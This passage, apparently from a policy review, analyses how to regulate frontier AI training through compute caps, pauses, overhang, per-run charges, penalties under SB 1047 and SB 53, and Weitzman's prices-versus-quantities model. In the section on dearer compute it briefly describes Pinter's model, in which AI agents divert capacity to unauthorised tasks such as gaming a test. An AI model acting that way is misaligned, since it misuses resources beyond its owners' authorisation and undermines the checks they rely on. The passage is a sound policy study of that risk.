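In the middle row, the firm has a 10 percent chance of discovering that the technology is harmful and stopping. Otherwise, its confidence that the technology is safe rises to two-thirds. It then expects to earn $0.33 billion per unit, slightly more than the tax, so it goes all the way to 20 units. The regulator would have stopped much earlier with the same information. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. With a higher tax, the firm needs more confidence before it proceeds. But if the technology can grow large enough, any constant tax that still leaves room for development can fail in the same way.

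Below the cap, the firm's extra knowledge can only help. The firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator, so if bad news makes it stop early, the regulator would have wanted to stop too. A tax on each unit of compute below the cap would sometimes stop the firm when the regulator wanted it to continue, and a subsidy would keep it going after bad news. If the firm wants to go past the cap, the regulator cannot tell whether the firm's evidence is strong or weak. The regulator therefore gets the best worst-case outcome by keeping the cap at the amount of compute it would have chosen using only its own information.

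The revised paper shows that without a hard limit, the worst-case loss can be unbounded. This happens when the regulator also doesn't know how much risk the firm will accept, and harm outgrows benefit without bound as development increases. The loss can result from a natural pattern of learning, in which each step that passes without a disaster makes the firm slightly more confident, so it continues until one occurs. If the regulator does know how much risk the firm will accept, a tax that rises steeply enough can also contain the damage.

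The bottom row of the table shows the cost of the guarantee. If the firm learns everything, the cap gives up $10.5 billion of expected benefit, so a regulator who expects developers to learn a lot before they scale up might reasonably choose a looser policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not think planning for the worst case is usually a good guide to policy, but they defend it for technologies whose harms are sudden and extreme.

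When the regulator also learns, the best cap changes with what it knows. In the example, if tests raised its confidence to 80 percent and it expected no further news, it would raise the cap from 2.5 units to 15. If tests lowered its confidence to 50 percent before development began, it would set the cap at zero. Assurances from the firm would not change the cap, because a firm with weak evidence would give the same assurances as one with strong evidence. The firm cannot gain by delaying in the hope of a looser rule, and the regulator has no reason to abandon the policy partway through.

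*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds time to the model, so people can learn about a technology either by scaling it up, which is risky, or by waiting, which delays its benefits. A cap that rises over time as evidence comes in gives the best guarantee, even if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer. This is the best theoretical support for a rising cap, but it only supports one that responds to evidence, not a fixed timetable that keeps raising the cap after bad news.

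Several of the assumptions fit AI training well. Developers know more than regulators, and they compete for large profits while the public bears much of the risk. The assumption of irreversibility holds for published models and discovered methods, though a company can delete a model it has kept private. The assumption that the firm is bolder than the regulator usually seems right, but it would fail if a government pressed a cautious company to go faster to beat a rival country.

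The economic model also fits badly because it assumes one firm and one scale of development, which leaves out rivals who carry on when that firm stops. If scale is measured in FLOP, the model also leaves out progress in methods. The most serious practical problem is deciding where to set the cap. The theorem's guarantee holds when the regulator is ignorant about the firm, but not when the regulator's own beliefs are wrong. In the example, the cap goes from zero to 15 units as confidence rises from 50 to 80 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme AI risks in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differ by a factor of about 100.

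### Limits on research compute and what they buy

Some proposals restrict a company's research without naming an amount of FLOP. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options that the US government could impose on its own companies. The group, which forecasts AI progress, would begin with the easiest:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would use all their compute to serve customers. They could still stockpile training data, and engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.
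- **Minimum shares.** At least 70 percent of compute, for example, would serve outside customers and 25 percent would go to safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so that any capability research disguised as safety would help their competitors too.
- **Older models for research.** Companies could automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to judge which uses count as research.
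- **A cap on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government might limit it to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month. Companies would press the assessors for lenient estimates, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked.

The group considers the risk cap the best of the four if governments can run it well. A fixed share for capability research slows progress most while models are still fairly weak, but the group thinks extra time is most useful later, when AI can do more of the safety work.

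A national pause also works only until other countries catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how much a delay of up to a year could improve safety. His model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. A laboratory divides a growing stock of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Each month, danger comes from operating a powerful model and from moving to a more powerful one, and accumulated safety knowledge reduces both risks. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, but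 wants to promise that the danger will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late.

The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgments: 18 months of development at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger 5.84 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, one halving takes 2.94 months even if the laboratory does nothing else, so it needs at least 17.2 months. The schedule allows 30. Both promises are therefore impossible if safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as he assumes. In general, keeping both promises requires

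productivity ≥ ln(*h* / *c*) / (*g* × (*T* + *L*))

where *h* is the danger of operating the final model without safety knowledge, *c* is the ceiling, *g* is the fastest monthly growth of safety knowledge at the assumed productivity, *T* is the full-speed schedule and *L* is the permitted delay.

That condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the laboratory also has to develop the model. Gan finds a plan that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed figure. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so development takes 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent, and the rest can still go to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value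 they would have received over five years. For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a working plan nor proves that none exists.

Both figures are fractions of a guess about how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Gan bases the guess on the AI Futures Project's judgment that a good safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and he treats that regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause. The narrow gap between the figures depends on early safety knowledge continuing to protect much stronger models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless along the way, his plan needs 2.2 times the necessary minimum research productivity, compared with 1.21 times in the main scenario. He also assumes that regulators can measure the monthly danger, that companies obey, that compute grows regardless of the rule, and that the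 rival's behavior amounts to a fixed deadline.

The ceiling alone does not ensure low risk. If danger stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, so the low risk in Gan's plan comes from the year of safety research. Limits on research compute likewise fix the pace of development, but the risk depends on what people do with the time. In one of his simulations, reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research delays the final model by a year. If the safety research produces nothing, the delay raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because dangerous models are in use for longer.

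A government could also expand safety research without capping capability research, by taking the compute from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two sources by how much service customers lose for the same reduction in risk. Taking compute from capability research delays both the finished model and the extra compute that customers would receive once that research ends. If customers would then get more than 63.5 percent of the laboratory's compute, they lose less service overall when the compute is taken from them now. Below 63.5 percent, some of the compute should come from capability research too.

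In the main scenario, shifting compute from serving customers to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research, so a research cap would add almost nothing. This conclusion reverses if capability research already takes more than about 64 percent of companies' compute. Gan cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to purposes other than serving paying customers. The conclusion also reverses if the government is willing to let customers lose three times as much service.

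### Overhang

The main objection to caps is overhang, the unused potential that builds up while training is restricted. Companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during a freeze, and can use everything at once when it ends. Suppose the largest possible run is 10^26 FLOP today and grows fourfold a year. The table shows the largest lawful run, in units of 10^26 FLOP, under a six-month freeze and two alternatives.

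| Month | No cap | Freeze, lifted at month 6 | Cap doubling each year, lifted at month 6 | Freeze, then a cap rising 25 percent a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 6, before lifting | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 6, after lifting | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

When the freeze ends, the largest run doubles at once, and evaluators cannot study models of intermediate size. A twofold jump is manageable, but overhang grows quickly with the length of the freeze, and after two years the jump would be sixteenfold. Better methods that companies had been unable to try at full scale would add to the surprise. The AI Futures Project compares unused compute to "dry tinder" and worries about it mainly for international agreements, which could last for years and then collapse.

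Defenders of caps reply that a slowly rising limit leaves less unused potential than a freeze. In the table, a cap that doubles each year reduces the jump at month 6 from 2 times to 1.4 times, but it has also delayed the frontier by only three months instead of six. After a year, it would produce the same six-month delay and twofold jump as the six-month freeze. As long as companies keep buying chips at the same rate, overhang depends on the length of the delay under either kind of cap. The advantage of a rising cap is that people can study somewhat larger models while it is in force.

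Lifting the cap gradually does more to prevent the jump. In the last column, the government keeps the cap after the freeze but raises it by 25 percent a month, and after about six and a half months the cap catches up with what companies can do. This works only if the government can keep the cap in place that long, which it could not do if the agreement were collapsing.

Catching up quickly may be less harmful than the objection supposes. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety. The laboratory waits while its models are fairly safe, then uses its larger stock of compute to pass through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the laboratory then waits with a dangerous model already in operation. The benefit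 of an early pause also depends on the assumption that the speed of progress doesn't affect how dangerous each gain in capability is. If faster progress makes each gain more dangerous, for example because evaluators cannot keep up, the rush after a pause could reduce safety by more than the pause improved it.

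## Charges and penalties attached to each run

Unlike a cap, a charge or penalty leaves the decision to train with the developer. The developer pays a charge for each lawful run and a penalty for each run that breaks a rule. People often confuse both with liability, under which the developer pays only after a model has caused harm, and could then owe anything up to the value of the company.

### The case for a price

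An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders, and a Pigouvian tax is a tax equal to that cost. The tax is named after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for such taxes in 1920. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts catastrophic risk among AI's externalities, because developers keep the gains from frontier models while everyone, including future generations, bears the risk.

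Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 million, so a charge of $1 million per 10^25 FLOP would equal it. Officials do not need to know how much a developer expects to make from the run. A developer that expects to make $50 million would pay the charge and train, while one that expects to make $6 million would drop the run, whose expected damage to other people is greater than that profit.

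The charge also raises money. Faivre and Cen note that federal appropriations for 2026 gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, up to $10 million. The charge on this one run would raise the same amount. They add that tax authorities already know how to audit companies, and that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, while most other bills need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster.

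Under a price on compute, however, two developers pay the same amount for equally large training runs, even if only one guards its model well. The charge gives them a reason to use less compute but no direct reason to be careful.

### Flat charges and charges per operation

A flat charge affects how many runs developers start, while a charge per operation also affects how large those runs are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's income from a run grows with compute as $100 million × ln(*C*), where *C* is the compute in units of 10^25 FLOP, and that each unit costs $10 million. The developer keeps adding compute until the next unit earns less than it costs, which happens at *C* = 10, or 10^26 FLOP. A flat charge does not change that comparison, but a charge of *t* million dollars per unit raises the cost of each unit to 10 + *t* million dollars, so the most profitable size falls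 to *C* = 100 / (10 + *t*).

| | No charge | Flat charge of $9.1 million | $1 million per 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable size (FLOP) | 10 × 10^25 | 10 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 |
| Amount the developer pays | 0 | $9.1 million | $9.1 million |
| Profit before the charge that a run needs to go ahead | Above 0 | Above $9.1 million | Above $9.5 million |

The two charges raise the same money and stop nearly the same unprofitable runs, but only the charge per operation makes the remaining runs smaller. This reduces capability slightly. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, a run 9 percent smaller has a loss about half a percent higher. Halving the run would take a charge of $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, equal to the cost of the computing itself.

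A flat charge per run can lead developers to train larger models. A developer might plan two specialised models of 5 × 10^25 FLOP each, which together would earn $3 million more than a single general model of 10^26 FLOP. If every run above 10^25 FLOP costs a flat $5 million, the developer owes $10 million for the two specialised models but only $5 million for the general one. Training the general model saves $5 million in charges and gives up $3 million in earnings, so the developer chooses it. Under a charge of $1 million per 10^25 FLOP, the developer owes $10 million either way and trains the two specialised models. Regulators worry most about models like the general one, which has twice the compute of either specialised model and a loss about 3 percent lower.

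The flat charge also adds a smaller share to the cost of larger runs. At $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, a $5 million fee adds 50 percent to the cost of a run at the threshold but 0.5 percent to the cost of a run a hundred times larger. A flat charge also requires a rule for when one run ends and another begins, since a developer could otherwise avoid a second fee by training its old model further. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had such a rule. Further training of a covered model would have produced a new covered model if the training used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws.

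One proposed formula, for a "data tax", comes close to a charge per operation without counting operations:

tax = Φ(*P*, *D*₂) − Φ(*P*, *D*₁), where Φ(*P*, *D*) = max(γ × *P* × *D* − *K*, 0)

*P* is the number of parameters, *D*₁ is the number of bytes of data the model had already trained on, and *D*₂ is the total after the new training. The rate γ depends on the type of data, and *K* is an exemption for small models. Since training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, the tax rises almost in proportion to compute once a model passes the exemption. Because the formula subtracts the tax already owed on earlier training, a developer pays the same total whether it trains a model in one stage or several.

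The proposal's worked example sets a tax of $1 billion, with no exemption, on a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 45 terabytes of text, which gives γ = 1.27 × 10^−16 dollars. Small, narrow models would owe very little at this rate. For example, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters trained on 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents.

The tax's weakness is how it measures data. The example describes GPT-3, and Faivre and Cen put that model's training data at about 240 billion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about one terabyte, so the example's 45 terabytes presumably include text that OpenAI filtered out before training. On one terabyte, the tax would be about $21 million instead of $1 billion. Dataset size also leaves out repeated passes over the same data and much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, both of which a FLOP count includes.

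### Penalties and the chance of getting caught

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of getting caught, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose skipping a required test saves $5 million and the government catches one violation in five. The fine must then exceed $25 million. If skipping the test also brings the launch forward by three months, and each month of sales is worth $100 million, the gain is $305 million and the fine must exceed $1.5 billion. Better inspection can do much of the same work. If the government caught four violations in five, a fine of about $380 million would be enough.

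The final text of SB 1047 in AGORA would have allowed the attorney general to seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one, based on average cloud prices at the time of training. The law firm Pillsbury gave the same percentages when the bill went to the governor. The bill covered models trained from scratch only if they cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for these models would have been above $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

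These fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped an audit with no such consequence would not have owed a fine, but the attorney general could still have asked a court to order it to comply.

The later laws in California and New York use fixed sums instead. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047's maximum first fine of $100 million would have been 100 times California's current maximum. But under the current law, developers can be penalized even if no harm has occurred. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025) records penalties for violating the law's duties, which include reporting a critical safety incident within 15 days.

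This difference greatly affects deterrence. Suppose one violation in a hundred leads to harm or an imminent threat, which always exposes the violation. Suppose also that inspectors catch one violation in five under a law that does not require harm. For the $1 billion model, the expected first fine is then $1 million under SB 1047 and $200,000 under SB 53. That is a fivefold gap, compared with a hundredfold gap between the maximum fines, and both expected fines are far below the $5 million the developer saved by skipping the test.

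SB 1047 relied more on damages, which the attorney general could have sought on top of the fine. The bill's threshold for critical harm from cyberattacks was $500 million of damage. A 1 percent chance of paying that much has an expected cost of $5 million, five times the expected fine.

A fine based on the cost of compute rises as training runs grow, but it also falls as training methods become more efficient. A developer that learns to train the same model with half the compute would face half the maximum fine, though the model would be just as dangerous. The EU avoids this problem by basing its maximum fine on worldwide turnover.

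### Harm larger than the firm

No fine or court judgment can take more from a company than the company has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is considering a run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm to others is $500 million. Even if courts always caught the developer and made it pay everything it had, its own expected loss would be only $50 million. It would therefore go ahead with the run for any expected profit above $50 million, and raising the fine would not change that. A severe enough disaster might also leave no working court to enforce a judgment.

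SB 1047 addressed a smaller version of this problem. It would have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to unreasonably avoid liability. This would have stopped a rich company from shielding itself by putting its most dangerous model in a subsidiary with no assets, but the group could still have lost no more than it owned.

A charge avoids the limit because the developer pays it before anything goes wrong. The developer in the example can easily afford $500 million, which is the full expected harm. A penalty for breaking a safety rule can also work, because it only has to outweigh the gain from the violation, not the harm from a catastrophe. If the government catches one violation in five, the threat of losing all $500 billion would deter any violation worth less than $100 billion. It might not deter a developer that expected the violation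 to give it control of the whole industry.

Charges and penalties both require knowledge that liability does not, because a court awarding damages can look at what happened. To set the charge, someone has to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance in advance. The penalty is useful only if someone writes a rule that reduces the danger.

### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Developers use compute for safety work as well as for making models more capable, so a charge could reduce both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each firm buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a firm's chance of winning a fixed prize. More safety lowers the chance of a disaster, which would cancel the prize and hurt every firm. The two production functions are

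performance = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

safety = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × performance^−θ

where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the compute spent on each, and *A* and *B* are constants. "Safety" here means the odds that the firm does not cause a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of 9 to 1. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to keep a model safe as its performance rises.

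Jensen and colleagues solve for the firms' best strategies numerically. When the firms are identical, raising the price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. For example, a price increase might lead every firm to halve its spending on both safety and performance. The smaller safety budget multiplies safety by 2^−α, but the weaker model is easier to keep safe, which multiplies safety by 2^(θβ). Safety rises overall when θβ > α.

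With α and β both at 0.5, the turning point is θ = 1. For a firm with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, halving both budgets cuts that chance to 7.3 percent if θ is 2 but raises it to 11.7 percent if θ is 0.5. A charge could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on the value of θ, which nobody knows. Jensen and colleagues note that far less research exists on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does.

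The model also gives reason to doubt that small developers should be exempt. Competition harms safety most when rivals are closely matched, because each then has the most to gain from neglecting safety. Cheaper compute for a firm that is somewhat behind can bring it closer to the leader and make both less safe. However, the model assumes that firms cannot leave the race, so it leaves out one of the main possible effects of a large charge, which is to drive some of them out. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the paper, Jensen writes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising, and that rewarding safe behavior, such as by giving discounts to firms that pass a safety audit, is probably much better.

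*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a more recent paper from the Bank for International Settlements, looks at charges on installed computing capacity instead of training runs. In its model, firms give capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks the owners did not authorise, such as gaming a test. More diversion raises the chance of an economy-wide loss. Each firm ignores its own small effect on that chance, so firms in a one-sector economy install too much capacity. In the paper's numerical example, the best level is about 14 percent below the market level.

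When there are two sectors, the effect of a charge depends on which one pays it. In the example below, AI agents divert 61 percent of capacity in the first sector and 0.25 percent in the second. The figures show the change per unit of charge, starting from no charge.

| Charge on | Total diversion | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| The sector with heavy diversion | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| The sector with little diversion | +0.024 | −0.007 |
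| Both sectors equally | −0.256 | +0.022 |

Taxing the well-behaved sector backfires because it changes relative prices. When that sector produces less, the other sector's goods become relatively less scarce and lose value, so the agents there have less reason to do useful work and divert more. The case for charging both sectors is stronger, since a small charge raised welfare in all 27 variations of the agents' rewards that Pinter tried. But the gain was tiny. A common charge of 10 percent of the average cost of installing more capacity was equivalent to a 0.047 percent rise in consumption.

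These results depend on illustrative numbers, and the model no longer supports a charge if owners can stop their agents from diverting capacity. Pinter also finds that moving a little spending from capacity to checking the agents' work raises welfare, which fits Jensen's preference for rewarding safety over simply raising prices.

### Objections to a charge

Much of the debate over compute taxes is about jobs and public revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favor a tax on the tokens that AI companies sell to final consumers, to replace revenue that governments may lose as AI displaces workers. They prefer it to a FLOP tax because a developer that halved the FLOP needed for the same output would halve its tax while displacing just as much work. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, disputes the need for such taxes and estimates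 that labor's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. These arguments don't settle whether to charge for dangerous training. For example, a token tax would collect nothing from a developer that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally.

Some objections do apply to a charge for risk. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), from the economics newsletter Economic Forces, relies on a well-known result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should not tax the inputs businesses use to make other things. A tax on compute makes drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection more expensive. This is a strong argument against taxing compute to raise revenue, but a much weaker one against a charge that corrects for harm, because without the charge compute is too cheap. A charge on large training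 runs is also narrower than a tax on all computing. If the hypothetical model brings in $1 billion in sales, a $10 million charge is 1 percent of that.

Economic Forces accepts that a corrective tax should equal the harm to others, but argues that the right tax on compute might be negative. Companies that buy chips help make later chips cheaper, and new uses of AI benefit people who never pay the developer. These benefits are plausible, but they come from computing at every scale, while the catastrophic risks come mainly from the most capable models. A government could therefore leave most compute untaxed, or subsidise it, and still charge for the largest runs.

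Another objection in the newsletter is that a legislature probably could not define taxable compute without also taxing video games and phones. Existing laws define training compute for very large models, so this is less of a problem for a charge on training runs, though each exemption would still attract lobbyists.

Finding the right rate is harder, because the highest plausible estimate of marginal harm in the first section's illustration was thirty times the lowest. If the estimates run from $0.2 million to $6 million per 10^25 FLOP, the most profitable run in the earlier example could be anywhere from 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the lowest charge to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the highest. A tonne of carbon does about the same damage whoever emits it, but the harm per operation depends on who has already trained what, since the first model with a dangerous new ability adds more risk than the fifth. A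 charge that rose as a run approached or passed the frontier would reflect this better than a single rate. Faivre and Cen suggest that a government unsure of the harm could set the rate low, which limits the damage from a mistake and still raises money. That is sensible if harm grows smoothly with compute, but a low charge gives little protection if one more step in capability could be disastrous.

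Companies could also train abroad. ITIF warns that a US tax would send investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without slowing AI worldwide. A government with a large market could respond by charging for every model sold there, wherever the developer trained it. A developer willing to give up that market would still avoid the charge.

A fixed charge also limits runs less as AI becomes more profitable. Suppose that in the earlier example, the income from a run of any given size doubles every year. With a charge of $1 million per 10^25 FLOP, the most profitable run grows from 9.1 × 10^25 to 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP in three years. To hold it at 10^26 FLOP, the government would have to raise the charge to $70 million per 10^25 FLOP, seven times the cost of the computing.

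Supporters of pricing can reply that the government should not want to hold a run's compute at a fixed amount. If the run has become more valuable and no more dangerous, it should be larger, and a government that insists on a fixed amount can use a cap or tradable permits. This argument holds only if what a developer will pay reflects the model's value to society. In a race, much of it may reflect the value of beating a rival, which benefits the winner but harms the rival.

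## How the shape of harm decides between a limit and a charge

A charge lets a developer train more when training becomes more profitable, while a cap holds compute at the same level whatever the developer learns. Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when that flexibility helps society. A regulator who knew everything could get the same result either way, because every cap has a matching charge at which the developer would choose the same amount of compute. The results differ only when the developer knows something the regulator did not know when it set the rule.

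### Weitzman's result for a training run

Let *q* be the compute in a run, in units of 10^25 FLOP, and count money in millions of dollars. After paying for the computing, the developer earns this much from one more unit:

*a* + θ − *vq*

The constant *a* is what the regulator expects the first unit to earn. The term θ is a surprise that only the developer sees, with mean zero and variance σ². The slope *v* measures how quickly further compute loses value. One more unit also does *hq* of harm to other people, so *h* measures how quickly the harm from each extra unit grows. We assume for now that whatever the developer earns is also a gain to society.

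The best cap is the amount at which expected marginal benefit equals marginal harm. Setting *a* − *vq* equal to *hq* gives

*q*₀ = *a* / (*v* + *h*)

The best charge per unit is *t* = *hq*₀, the marginal harm at that amount. The developer trains until the next unit earns no more than *t*, so it chooses

*q* = *q*₀ + θ/*v*

Average compute is the same as under the cap, but the developer uses more after a good surprise and less after a bad one. Compared with the cap, this changes the developer's earnings, before it pays the charge, by *t*θ/*v* + θ²/(2*v*). It changes the harm by *t*θ/*v* + *h*θ²/(2*v*²). The charge itself only moves money from the developer to the government. Subtracting harm from earnings cancels the first terms, and θ² averages σ², so

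advantage of the charge over the cap = σ²(*v* − *h*) / (2*v*²)

The charge is better if *v* is larger than *h*, and the cap is better if *h* is larger. The table uses *a* = 6 and *v* = 1, and θ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so σ² = 1.

| | Harm rises slowly (*h* = 0.5) | Harm rises steeply (*h* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute under the best cap | 4 | 1.5 |
| Best charge per unit | 2 | 4.5 |
| Compute under the charge, after a bad or good surprise | 3 or 5 | 0.5 or 2.5 |
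| Ideal compute, after a bad or good surprise | 3.33 or 4.67 | 1.25 or 1.75 |
| Average advantage of the charge | +0.25 | −1 |

When harm rises slowly with compute, the surprise changes the ideal amount of compute a lot, and a developer paying the charge chooses an amount fairly close to that ideal. The ideal amount hardly changes when harm rises steeply, so the developer adjusts its compute too much under the charge.

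These advantages are worth only $250,000 and $1 million because the assumed surprise is small, at $1 million per 10^25 FLOP. They grow with the square of the surprise, so a surprise ten times as large would make them a hundred times as large. But Weitzman derived the formula as an approximation for modest uncertainty, so it becomes less reliable as the surprises grow.

A charge is risky when *v* is small, because a slight mistake in the rate then leads to a huge change in compute. With *v* at 0.1 and *h* at 0.5, the charge's advantage falls from +0.25 to −20. Weitzman remarks that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can. The cap's advantage grows without limit if harm becomes very steep or if the developer's marginal benefit becomes very flat. The charge's advantage does so only if both slopes approach zero while *v* stays above *h*.

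Regulators may also not know how strongly developers will respond to a charge. Weitzman shows that this uncertainty changes *h* in the formula to *h*(1 + δ²), where δ² is the variance of the response relative to its average. In the first column of the table, the charge loses all its advantage when δ² reaches 1.

The formula treats a cap as an order to use exactly *q*₀, but developers can stop below a cap after a very bad surprise, so the formula slightly understates the value of a cap. It also compares only one fixed charge rate with one fixed limit, and a combination of the two can do better than either alone.

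### Why not knowing the harm settles nothing

In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about how dangerous the next run will be is not a reason to prefer a cap to a charge, though people often argue that it is. Let marginal harm be *hq* + η, where η is a second surprise that averages zero and is independent of θ. The developer does not pay for the harm, so it does not react to η under either rule. The extra harm is η*q*₀ under the cap and η(*q*₀ + θ/*v*) under the charge, and both average zero.

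*Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (Adar and Griffin, 1976) also finds that taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights give the same expected surplus when only the damage is uncertain. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) finds that the same result holds over two periods. A government that raises its average estimate of harm should lower the cap or raise the charge, but it has no reason yet to prefer one to the other.

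Uncertainty about the slope of harm works differently, because the choice depends on the average slope. If officials apply the thirtyfold range from the first section's illustration to *h*, and think there is an 80 percent chance that it is 0.2 and a 20 percent chance that it is 6, the average is 1.36. With *v* at 1, they should choose the cap, even though there is an 80 percent chance that the charge would be better.

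### When profit and danger rise together

The result for uncertain harm changes if the two surprises are related. The average of η × θ/*v* is then no longer zero, and the formula becomes

advantage of the charge = σ²(*v* − *h*) / (2*v*²) − cov(θ, η) / *v*

where cov(θ, η) is the covariance, which is positive if high profits tend to come with high harm. With *h* at 0.5 and the other values as before, a covariance of 0.4 turns the charge's advantage of +0.25 into −0.15. The developer expands its run just when each extra unit does more harm than the regulator expected.

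Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, finds that in environmental policy, plausible numbers can reverse a recommendation in this way from a price to a quantity, and that the opposite reversal is less likely. A charge is not always best even when marginal harm is constant. With *h* at zero, the charge has an advantage of 0.5 before correlation is counted, and a covariance of 0.6 lowers it to −0.1. Stranlund (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies*, states more generally that when the uncertainties are correlated, constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be the best policy.

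Uncertainty about harm matters when harm and profit are correlated, because it magnifies the effect of the correlation. The covariance between surprises in harm and profit equals their correlation times their standard deviations. The charge in the first column of the table loses its advantage at a correlation of 0.25 if harm is as variable as profit, and at 0.025 if harm is ten times as variable.

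For frontier models, profit and danger are probably positively correlated, because the same ability often creates both. Security teams will pay more for a model that turns out to be unexpectedly good at finding flaws in software, and attackers can do more with it. A model that can work unsupervised for a week is worth more to customers and gives its developer less chance to notice a problem. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, generally credits taxes with letting the most valuable uses of AI continue, but makes an exception for cases where those willing to pay the most also bring the most risk, such as AI that speeds up AI research.

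Other surprises could raise profits and reduce accidents, such as a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. With a covariance of −0.4, the charge's advantage over a limit rises from 0.25 to 0.65.

Competition has the same effect as a positive correlation between harm and profit. If 40 percent of any surprise in what a developer will pay for compute reflects customers it would take from a rival, society gains only the other 60 percent. This counts as a covariance of 0.4 in the formula, so the cap does better than the charge even if harm and profit are otherwise unrelated.

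Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find a similar pattern in how fast society should adopt a new technology while still learning about its risks. According to the published version, if damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth calls for slower adoption. Relaxing the rules because a technology had become more productive would then be a mistake.

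### Sudden harm at an unknown point

Weitzman's straight lines leave out sudden jumps in harm. If everyone knew that any run above a certain size would cause a disaster, a cap just below that size would obviously be best, and Weitzman warns against "fooling around" with prices in such cases. More generally, whether a sudden danger calls for a cap depends on how well officials can locate the run size at which it begins.

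In a variant of the table's example, the developer's run causes a single loss of $20 million if it passes some danger point, instead of steadily rising harm. In the first case, officials know only that this point lies between 0 and 10 units, with every value equally likely. Each extra unit then adds a tenth of the loss, or $2 million, to expected harm. Expected marginal harm is therefore constant, even though the actual loss happens all at once, and the charge outperforms the cap by $0.5 million.

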